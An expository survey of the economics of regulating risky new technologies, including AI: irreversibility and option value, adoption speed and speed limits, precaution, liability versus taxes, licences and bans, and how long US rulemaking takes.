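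Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that how much use it takes to learn something is therefore an important practical question. They also doubted that use is often the only way to learn. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but answers about environmental damage usually come from research, which can go ahead without the development.

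*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, if the average forecast of how good the technology will become stays the same, greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and of running a limited trial, but doesn't change the value of immediate full deployment. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to experiment as well as to wait.

### Rules are hard to undo too

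Restrictions have irreversible costs of their own. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's smoke. If the pollution later proves less harmful than expected, nobody gets back the money spent on scrubbers, so there is some value in waiting before requiring them. When environmental damage is lasting, there is also value in acting early, because later action cannot restore what is lost. A conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can be biased towards regulation or against it, depending on which effect is larger.

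Uncertainty is a reason to prefer early measures that cost little to reverse. Lifting a six-month hold on sales costs much less than reversing an order to rebuild every factory, though a small company may not survive six months without revenue.

The expectation of better science can be a reason to act early or to wait. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that builds up as people consume it. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more before the model's second period. That society has a reason to consume more now, because it can cut back later if the findings are bad. But it also faces a riskier future, since its later consumption will depend on the findings, and people often prepare for a riskier future by cutting back early.

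Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. The prospect of better science leads to earlier restraint only if prudence, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In a standard formula for how people value consumption, a single number, γ, determines both attitudes, and the condition holds only when γ is below 1. In the many economic models that set γ at 1 or more, the prospect of better science gives no extra reason for restraint today and may even be a reason for less, although the risk itself can still justify restraint.

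*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### How fast should a new technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) applies these ideas to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At some unknown date, society may discover that the new technology has many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

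Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming at all, then μ changes at the rate

μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ)

If 20 of 100 possible worlds are heading for a disaster and λ is 5% a year, about one of the 20 has its disaster in the first year. That leaves 19 dangerous worlds among the 99 where nothing has happened, so the probability of being in a dangerous world falls from 20% to about 19.2%. After 20 years without a disaster, it is 8.4%.

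A sector should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη[O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gN)]

Here N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates gN and gO. The number α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δN is the yearly damage from using it after a disaster. The discount rate ρ reduces the weight of later years, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

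The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is roughly the chance that a disaster arrives this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output in all future years plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Acemoglu and Lensman then tried plausible numbers. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch away from it. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Both technologies start at the same quality, and the old one improves by 2% a year. The discount rate is 4%.

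Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Putting the same numbers into their formula gives the path below, with full adoption after roughly 43 and 59 years.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the slower-growing technology | Sectors using the faster-growing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
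| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

A better technology can spread more slowly because its expected loss can outweigh its larger gain. Consider, for example, a sector in year 30 where damage after a disaster would be twice the technology's output. In units of the old technology's yearly output, switching to the slower-growing technology gains 0.20 that year against an expected loss of 0.18, so the sector should switch. Switching to the faster-growing one gains 0.72 against an expected loss of 1.20, so the sector should wait.

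The expected loss rises so much because damage grows along with the technology and, in a stuck sector, continues forever. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The loss from a short delay rises much less. When a technology improves almost as fast as the discount rate, its benefits in the distant future have nearly the same present value as today's, so losing one early year removes only a small part of the total.

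The effect takes time to appear. In the table, slightly more sectors use the faster-growing technology after 20 years, because it overtakes the old one sooner and the least dangerous sectors can already benefit. Its adoption falls behind soon afterwards.

Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, companies in the most dangerous sector bear a little under half of it. By their formula, full adoption then takes about 31 and 40 years instead of 43 and 59. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation with AI could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. Taxing every sector equally would slow adoption without changing the order. A government could instead keep the technology out of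 the most dangerous sectors until a set date, but it would need to know roughly which sectors those are.

### Testing the assumptions

These dates depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the initial probability of disaster is 5% instead of 20%, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 and 35 years for the two technologies. The dates also depend on the assumption that the new technology begins no better than the old one, which means that early delay sacrifices almost no benefit. If it began 20% better, full adoption would take about 35 years for the slower-growing technology, but still about 57 for the faster-growing one.

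The model treats society as neutral towards risk, so a certain loss of 1 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing 100. Most people would pay to avoid the gamble, particularly if it could ruin them, and this aversion to risk usually favours more caution. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion could matter a great deal. They cite a model by the economist Charles I. Jones in which the decision to use a technology that might cause human extinction depends crucially on how strongly people dislike risk.

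They also assume that damage is proportional to capability. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, since a more persuasive chatbot can spread more persuasive lies, but less so where better products are also safer. If the yearly damage stayed fixed while the technology improved, faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner. Even with proportional damage, the result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. There, adoption should be faster when growth is faster, but still gradual.

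The model's most important assumption is that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from real-world use and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation. Under his assumption, adopting AI sooner reveals harms sooner, and the case for adopting it quickly is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and disruption to education, which are hard to assess without putting products on the market.

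Gans is probably right about harms that depend on how millions of people behave. But his argument only supports using a technology enough to learn about those harms, which may take far less than full adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he calls for small experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention trials in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

Leaded petrol shows a weakness in both accounts, because the public learned little from either time or use while hardly anyone outside the industry was looking for harm. Someone who started in 1925 with a 20% probability of disaster, and used the belief equation to update it after each year without bad news, would have lowered it to about 3% by 1965. A lack of bad news is reassuring only if someone competent is looking for harm, so the speed of learning depends partly on how much a government spends on research.

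### A speed limit for technology

The company developing a technology usually knows more about it than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for a policy that would work tolerably well whatever the company learns privately. The danger they identified is weak optimism. Suppose a company will continue as long as it thinks its product is at least 60% likely to be safe, while society would want 90%. Every month without an accident makes the company slightly more confident, so it keeps going, even though society would want it to stop while its estimate is below 90%.

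Without regulation, the worst-case harm to society can be unlimited. A tax that rises in proportion to development may not prevent this, because the company can become just optimistic enough to pay it. A fixed entry fee and a hard limit on development provide the best guarantee. Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra for continuing, so it can still stop in response to bad news.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting to this model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Some information arrives only as the technology grows, and some arrives with time. The company learns at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it takes a large share of the gains.

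The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that changes as the regulator learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose for expanding the technology if she controlled it herself, using only what she knows now and what she learns along the way. Companies may not exceed the cap, and they pay nothing if they stay below it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved two theorems about this policy. The first is that society does at least as well under the speed limit as it would if the regulator ran the technology herself, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can do better than her own best plan. If the company does know more, its knowledge can only help. It will go slower than the cap only when the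 risk worries even a company that likes risk, and then society benefits from the slower pace too.

The second theorem shows why a regulator would stick to a speed limit when the technology can take only a finite number of levels. Several policies offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the speed limit is the only one of them that she will never later want to replace with something clearly better. For example, a policy might reward a company for expanding up to the cap. The regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because without it the company would sometimes stop earlier, to society's benefit. Companies that expected this would have little reason to believe in the promised reward.

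### What better information is worth

The guarantee in the first theorem equals the value of the regulator's own best plan, so it depends on what she can find out. A better-informed regulator can always ignore the extra information and follow her old plan, so information can raise the guarantee but never lower it.

The two-period example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the harm is permanent and the regulator can test the technology during the first period without anyone using it.

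| What the regulator's test can do | Her best plan | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allow full use at once | 2 |
| Catch 60% of harmful technologies and wrongly flag 40% of safe ones | Allow full use at once | 2 |
| Catch 80% and wrongly flag 10% | Wait, then allow it if it passes | 5.1 |
| Identify every technology correctly | Wait, then allow it if it is safe | 7 |

In this example, the 80% test is worth 3.1. The 60% test is worth nothing, because the loss from waiting for such an unreliable result exceeds the benefit of having it. A small amount of expertise may therefore make no difference to a regulator's decisions, while somewhat more makes a large difference. So policymaking capacity is valuable in the model even when the regulator has all the legal power she needs.

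A regulator who cannot learn anything may be too strict. If the probability of harm were 0.4, she would ban the technology, for a guaranteed value of 0. A perfect test would raise the expected value to 6, because she could allow the 60% of technologies that are safe.

### What the regulator must see and stop

A speed limit requires the regulator to measure the scale of the technology while it is growing. For a medicine, she could count patients. For an AI model, she might measure the computing power used to train it or the number of people using it, but a more efficient training method could make the model more dangerous without raising either. She also has to stop the company before it crosses the limit, because a fine afterwards does not undo an irreversible step, and it deters a company only if it exceeds the expected profit and the company can pay it.

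The model has only one company and one regulator. In practice, a limit on one company may give its rivals the lead, and a national limit does not bind companies abroad. The guarantee holds whatever the company might know, but it does not protect against the regulator's mistakes about how likely or how serious the harm is. If she puts the probability of permanent harm at 10% when the evidence supports 30%, she will allow full use at once, and the speed limit will have no effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

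Slower growth can also give scientists time to reduce the danger itself, by developing a vaccine or a safer design, and give legislators time to write better laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this possibility by assuming that a harmful technology may become safe over time, but is less likely to the further it has spread. The speed limit keeps both of its properties, though the cap has to account for the added benefit of waiting.

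### Precaution and permission

Political arguments about new technology more often appeal to general principles than to models. One such principle, the precautionary principle, has a weak and a strong form. The best-known weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction, but it does not specify how much evidence a government should require or how much it should spend. Gollier and colleagues call it "devoid of practical content", though they think its main message is clear.

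The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology, the opposite of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong form, taken literally, rules out precautions too, because they also carry risks, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, add that governments can misuse the principle for protectionism, for example by citing scientific doubt to keep out foreign goods.

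Permissionless innovation reverses the strong form of the precautionary principle. Thierer defended it in a 2014 book of the same name, arguing that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case in advance that an invention will do serious harm. In practice, this exception brings it close to the weak precautionary principle. The main disagreement is over how strong the case for harm must be and who has to make it.

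The two-period example shows when each approach works. In the table, strong precaution means no use until someone has shown that the technology is safe. Permissionless innovation means immediate full use, with a ban if harm appears. The trial runs at a tenth of full scale and reveals any harm.

| Circumstances | Strong precaution | Permissionless innovation | Small trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm, and it is permanent | 7 | 2 | 6.5 |
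| Time reveals the harm, and a ban stops it | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Only use reveals the harm, and it is permanent | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Only use reveals the harm, and a ban stops it | 0 | 8 | 7.1 |

Strong precaution does best when the harm is permanent and researchers can discover it without widespread use. It does worst when the required proof of safety can only come from use, because the technology then never gets started. Permissionless innovation does best when a later ban will stop the harm. A small trial is never far behind the best choice, so it is useful to a regulator who does not know which situation she faces.

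However, a small trial can miss some kinds of harm. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it. Some harms take decades to appear, and others, such as the effect of social media on a whole school, may not appear until nearly everyone has joined. To detect these harms, a regulator needs longer or larger trials, or another source of evidence.

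The case for permissionless innovation also relies on governments to act once they know of the harm, and Collingridge warned that acting is costly by then. When the harm would have come to light over time even without use, waiting is worth 7. Immediate use is worth 8 if the government is certain to ban the technology after bad news, and 2 if it never does. Waiting is therefore better if there is more than a one in six chance that the government will fail to stop a technology it knows to be harmful.

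## Choosing between taxes, liability, licences and bans

A government that has decided to restrict a technology can tax the harm, leave victims to sue, set safety standards, require a licence, cap how much people use it, or ban the product. Economists call a tool ex ante if it applies before anyone suffers harm, as a licence does, and ex post if it applies afterwards, as liability does.

### What each tool requires

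To set a Pigouvian tax, officials must estimate the damage in money and be able to measure whatever causes it. They don't need to know how to reduce the harm, because a company that pays for each ton of pollution will look for the cheapest way to emit less. This works only if the tax falls on the harm itself, since a company that pays a fixed $15 for every device it sells doesn't lower its tax bill by making the device safer. Legislatures usually have to approve a new tax, though companies may change their plans as soon as they expect one.

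Of the four tools, liability requires the government to know the least in advance, because courts put a figure on harm only after it has happened. Existing law also covers many new products from their first day on sale, so a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to be careful immediately, even if a judgment would take years. For this to work, courts must be able to trace the injury to the company, value it and collect the money. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a court must also decide how much care was enough.

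A safety standard sets out the precautions companies must take, while a licensing law requires them to get permission before they sell, as makers of new medicines must. For either, officials need to understand the technology well enough to recognise a dangerous design, and they need inspectors or examiners. Licensing can protect people from the first sale onwards, but only where a licensing law already exists. Standards usually come later, because someone first has to work out which precautions help.

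To ban a product, officials need to know only whether it does more harm than good. A ban can stop new sales as soon as the law takes effect, but existing users may carry on, as most Australians under 16 did with social media. A cap on use is more demanding, because officials have to set a limit and then track how much people use.

### Liability or safety rules?

The Harvard economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules.

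| Consideration | Liability works better when | Safety rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than officials do | Officials know more than the company does |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who hurt them and have lost enough to sue | Many people each lose a little, or the cause is hard to prove |
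| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Inspections cost less than the lawsuits they prevent |

Either regulation or liability can be cheaper to administer. A regulator has to check companies that never hurt anyone, while courts act only when someone sues. But lawsuits are expensive. By several estimates, running the liability system in the United States costs a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

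These considerations often conflict when the technology is new. Its developer usually knows most about the risk, which favours liability, but the harm may be too large for the developer to pay for or too widely spread for anyone to sue. Shavell concluded that governments had broadly made sensible choices, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulating major dangers to health and the environment. A government can narrow the gap in knowledge by funding research itself, which Congress failed to do with leaded petrol.

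Governments can also combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally best because each has a different weakness. For example, a regulator who doesn't know which factories store chemicals near a school might set one standard for all factories. An owner who knows her factory is beside a school has a reason to exceed that standard, because she could be sued. An owner with too little money to fear a lawsuit must still meet the standard.

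Safety rules can encourage a new industry. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of an unpredictable judgment discourages companies from starting useful businesses. A government can reduce that risk by setting standards in advance and lowering the penalties for companies that comply. In some situations, compliance should protect a company from lawsuits altogether. This protection is risky for a technology that the regulator barely understands, because the standard may be inadequate.

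### The firm that cannot pay

A company has little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Suppose an accident has a 1% probability and would cause $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so its expected liability is $1 million.

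Now suppose a $5 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. Society would gain $5 million on average, but the company would refuse, because it would be spending $5 million to save $1 million. It would need at least $500 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. If no precaution were available, the company would build any plant that earned more than $1 million, though only earnings above $10 million would justify the risk.

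A negligence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.8 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the company would refuse the precaution because it would save only $0.5 million in expected payments. Under a negligence rule, the company would take the precaution if a court would accept it as sufficient care, because avoiding liability completely would save $1 million. The company would still refuse the $5 million precaution under either rule.

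Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see what the company does. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover is $10 million if the company skips the $5 million precaution and nothing if it doesn't, so the company would take the precaution. Few companies in this position would buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear.

Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to take precautions that the insurer can't observe. An insurer can check that a plant has installed a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators. A fully insured company then has less reason to train them than an uninsured one with $100 million at stake. The Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently out of this concern. Insurers also have to estimate the chance of an accident, which is difficult for a technology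 with no accident record.

Shavell discusses several other remedies:

- **Minimum assets.** A government could admit only companies worth $1 billion, but this would exclude smaller ones that would willingly pay the $10 million of expected harm.
- **Wider liability.** Courts could pursue a parent company or the shareholders, which helps if they have money and some control over the risk.
- **Criminal penalties.** Managers may fear prison more than bankruptcy, but trials and prisons are costly.
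- **Safety rules.** A regulator could simply order the $5 million precaution, if she knows that it exists. Where some risk remains, a company that follows the rules pays nothing for it, so too many companies may enter the business.

Since each remedy has flaws, he suggests that a combination would probably work best.

### Taxes or quantity limits?

If officials knew all the costs and benefits of reducing pollution, they could get the same result from a tax or a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman asked which works better when officials lack this information. He argued that they need the same facts to set the right tax as to set the right limit, contrary to the common view that taxes require less information.

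In his model, the government sets either a price for each ton of pollution or an amount that companies must clean up. It has to choose before it knows what cleaning up will cost. Companies then discover the cost and respond. The expected advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the quantity is better if it is negative. The variance σ² measures how far off the government's estimate of marginal cost is likely to be, where marginal cost is the cost of cleaning up one more ton. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as companies clean up more, and is positive. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of cleaning up one more ton changes, and is negative because each ton does less good than the last.

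For example, suppose the marginal cost of cleanup rises by $2 a ton for each extra thousand tons, and turns out to be $10 a ton higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 100. Under a price, companies clean up 5,000 tons more than planned when the cost is low and 5,000 tons less when it is high. This flexibility is worth $25,000 on average. But it also makes the amount of pollution vary, and how much that matters depends on B″.

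| Fall in marginal benefit per extra thousand tons | Gain from flexibility | Loss from varying pollution | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| $6 | $25,000 | $75,000 | −$50,000 |

For greenhouse gases, Δ is positive, which favors a price over a quantity limit. The gases build up over many years, so one year's emissions hardly change the total, and each ton emitted that year does about the same damage. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price would produce several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

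Weitzman gives the example of a river that is almost too dirty for swimming. A little more pollution would make it unfit, so the government needs to control the amount. The same reasoning applies to a new technology that is harmless up to some threshold and dangerous beyond it.

Pricing pollution has a greater advantage when many companies have different cleanup costs, because those that can clean up cheaply clean up more. Sometimes the choice depends instead on what regulators can measure. The amount of pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

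The choice also matters less to a government that can revise its rules quickly. Weitzman's comparison assumes that officials cannot correct a mistaken price or quantity for some time. If they could correct it continually as they learned, and companies responded at once, prices and quantities would work equally well. Slow governments therefore have more to lose by choosing the wrong tool, especially for a new technology whose costs they can barely estimate.

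### Planning for the worst case

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* compared one fixed price with one fixed quantity. Kang's (2026) paper of the same title lets the tax rate vary in any way with a person's use, and still finds a strong case for limits.

In Kang's model, the regulator knows how much people want a product and the average harm per unit of use, but not which users cause the harm. She wants a robust policy, one that does best under the worst pattern of harm consistent with what she knows. Her best choice is to cap each person's use and not tax use below the cap.

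Suppose 90 people use a product for 10 hours a month and 10 people use it for 100 hours. The average person does $1 of harm per hour. If everyone is equally harmful, total harm is $1,900 a month. In the worst case, the ten heavy users cause all the harm, at $10 an hour each, for a total of $10,000. Capping each person's use at 40 hours a month would cut that to $4,000. A tax would also reduce heavy use, but it would discourage light users too, who would lose some of the product's benefits without any reduction in the worst-case harm from their using it less.

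If people either use a product or don't, the choice is between a ban and no intervention. The regulator should ban the product if its average harm exceeds its average benefit, counting the benefit to non-buyers as zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is also a quantity limit.

The result changes if the regulator knows more. If she knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per hour, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. If she knows the most harm any user could do per hour, Kang's reasoning implies a tax with a low rate up to a threshold and a higher rate beyond it.

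Kang disagrees with Weitzman most clearly about pollution that does the same damage per ton at any level. B″ is then zero, so Weitzman's formula favours a price, whereas Kang's regulator, who plans for the worst case, orders a fixed amount of clean-up. Weitzman's formula assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit, while Kang allows any relationship. In the worst case, clean-up is most valuable when it is most expensive, which is when companies facing a price do the least. Weitzman had noted this danger, and a version of his formula that allows for it favours the quantity if the covariance between the two surprises is more than half of σ².

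Worst-case reasoning gives no weight to how unlikely the worst case is. It suits a regulator who has no idea who causes the harm. Harm sometimes comes from a small group; Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of the alcohol. But even rough data on users could justify a tax instead of a limit, so a regulator should look for such data first.

### Liability for a technology that is still changing

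Weitzman and Kang take the technology as given. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers how regulation affects what scientists invent next. In his model, scientists choose which of two rival technologies to improve, and companies choose which to use. Either technology may be harmful, and people find out only once it is used.

Gans focuses on harmful technologies that are not worth using in their basic version but become worthwhile once scientists improve them. Suppose the basic version is worth 10, the improved version is worth 20, and either does harm of 15. Society loses 5 from the basic version and gains 5 from the improved one.

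A ban on research leaves companies using the basic version of the harmful technology. A ban on use prevents this but gives scientists no reason to develop the improved version. A tax of 15 makes the basic version unprofitable and still rewards scientists for improving it. Liability does the same, and also makes companies consider the possible harm from a rival technology that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

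Suppose the rival is still in its basic version, worth 10, and has a one in three chance of being harmful. Its expected harm is 5, so it is worth 5 on average, the same as the improved version of the technology known to be harmful. A tax applies only to known harms, so companies compare 5 for the harmful technology with 10 for the rival, and favour the rival too strongly. Under liability, they expect to pay for the rival's harm too. Gans assumes that nobody can pay more than the technology produces, which limits the payment to 10. Companies then value the rival at about 6.7, so they still favour it, but by less than under a tax.

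Gans ranks liability first, then the tax, then a ban on use, and a ban on research last, though the first three can sometimes tie. Liability comes first partly because governments in his model tax a technology only after finding evidence of harm, since an earlier tax would be politically difficult. A tax on expected harm would do at least as well as liability under some further assumptions about research. Gans also assumes that victims can recover money from both the developer and the user, and he calls even the use of liability a relatively optimistic assumption in practice.

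### Catastrophic, diffuse and slow harms

Gans accepts that his ranking weakens when the harm is very large. If the harm exceeds the value of even the improved version of a technology, nobody should use the technology once it is known to be harmful, and the case for a ban is stronger. Liability can also fail before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful. Suppose a technology is worth 20 and has a 10% chance of doing harm of 500. The expected harm is 50, but under Gans's cap a company expects to pay only 2, so it goes ahead. The same problem arises when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, and a licence or a ban avoids it by stopping the company beforehand.

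In the model, companies always face a claim for the harm they cause, but this assumption fails when harms are diffuse. If victims sue over only one harm in ten, expected liability falls to a tenth of the damage. Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages by ten, but only against companies rich enough to pay. A tax suits diffuse harms better because the government can charge for the total damage without anyone having to sue.

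Harms can also take decades to discover, as with leaded petrol, but Gans's model has only two periods. A company that discounts future costs at 5% a year treats $10 million in damages due in 40 years as a cost of about $1.4 million today, unless it expects the court to add interest. The company may also no longer exist by then. A tax or a ban would come no sooner if nobody knew about the harm. A licence can require long studies before sale, but these delay the product's release.

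Gans's ranking is therefore most convincing for moderate harms that appear quickly, have an obvious cause and come from companies that can pay. Shavell also favoured liability under mostly the same conditions.

### Knowledge, staff and time

The table assumes that a government already has ordinary courts but no special law for the technology.

| Tool | Knowledge | Staff | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
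| Liability | Little in advance; later, who caused the harm and what it cost | Judges and expert witnesses | At once for companies that expect to pay; often years for victims |
| Compulsory insurance | How large the harm could be | A few officials, plus insurers who can assess the risk | After a law passes and insurers offer cover |
| Tax on the harm | The damage per unit | Measurement specialists and tax collectors | After a law passes, and then as companies adjust |
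| Quantity limit | How much use or pollution is acceptable | People to count it and stop any excess | When the rule comes into force |
| Safety standard | Which precautions work and what they cost | Engineers and inspectors | After rulemaking, and then as companies change their equipment |
| Licence | Whether each product is safe enough to sell | Expert examiners, with more needed as applications grow | After a law passes; from then on, before each first sale |
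| Ban | Whether total harm exceeds total benefit | Investigators to find sellers and users | When the law comes into force for new sales; later for existing users |

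## How long a rule takes to make, and how it can be made faster

Safety standards, licences and limits on use protect people only after officials have written the detailed rules behind them. In the United States, Congress usually sets the aim in a law and leaves the details to an agency, which may take anywhere from a few months to almost two decades to write them.

### From agenda to enforcement

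The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards for most American workplaces. A new standard may start with a petition, a scientific study or something inspectors have noticed, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. OSHA then asks the public for information or announces the project in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules federal agencies are working on.

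OSHA staff then have to show that the hazard poses a significant risk, that employers have the technology to control it, and that each affected industry can afford to. They visit workplaces to gather evidence, but usually only where the employer agrees. They can also survey an industry, but designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. If the standard would seriously affect many small businesses, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months.

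The draft next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules. Its review typically takes about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). That figure covers only the formal review. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that OIRA may also get involved before it begins, and that agencies may spend extra time preparing for OIRA's objections.

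Notice and comment comes next. The agency publishes the draft, anyone may comment on it, and staff revise it in response. OSHA also holds public hearings, where witnesses can be cross-examined. The draft can change a lot at this stage. An analysis of hundreds of rules from 2016 to 2026 on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, found that agencies kept about a third of the proposed obligations unchanged and dropped most of the rest.

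After a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule. GAO explains that a rule with a large economic impact cannot take effect for another 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider it. Opponents can also sue, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency did not follow the required procedure, exceeded its legal powers or gave poor reasons. OSHA has to support its standards with more evidence than most agencies do. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, which Revesz (2025) discusses in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. Inspectors can start enforcing the rule once employers have had time to comply.

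In the European Union (EU), the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. A regulation then applies directly in every member state, sometimes in stages, as with the EU AI Act. A directive takes longer, because each country has to write its own law to carry it out. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took more than six years from the Commission's proposal in January 2012 until it began to apply in May 2018.

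The closest EU equivalent of an American agency rule is a delegated act, in which the Commission fills in technical details after consulting national experts. Parliament or the Council usually has two months to block the act, and neither can amend it. The most serious challenge to an American rule more often comes in court, after the agency has finished it.

### Why the measurements differ

GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, and the average was seven years and nine months. The slowest was a standard for scaffolding on building sites, which OSHA began in 1977 and finished in 1996.

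The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, found a much shorter time for major rules, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million. Half of the 361 it studied took 401 days or less. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee studied a far larger group of rules, many of them minor, and estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years.

| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
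|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Average of 7 years 9 months |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules from 71 agencies and offices, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Median of 401 days |
| Yackee and Yackee | 14,495 rules begun in 1988–2006 | Published proposal | Mostly well under 2 years |

The measured length of a rulemaking depends heavily on when the count starts. OSHA's standards took an average of 93 months in all, but only 39 months from the published proposal, so a study that counts from the proposal misses more than half of the time OSHA spent.

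The choice of rules matters even more. The four OSHA rules in the Cato study took an average of ten years, so how the study measured time does not explain why its typical rule looked quick. The office that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, needed just over a year for its typical major rule, while the EPA's air pollution office needed two and a half years. Medicare's update of hospital payments counts as major because of the money involved, but officials write a similar one every year. The sample also included 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal or earlier agenda entry. Excluding them raises the median to 440 days.

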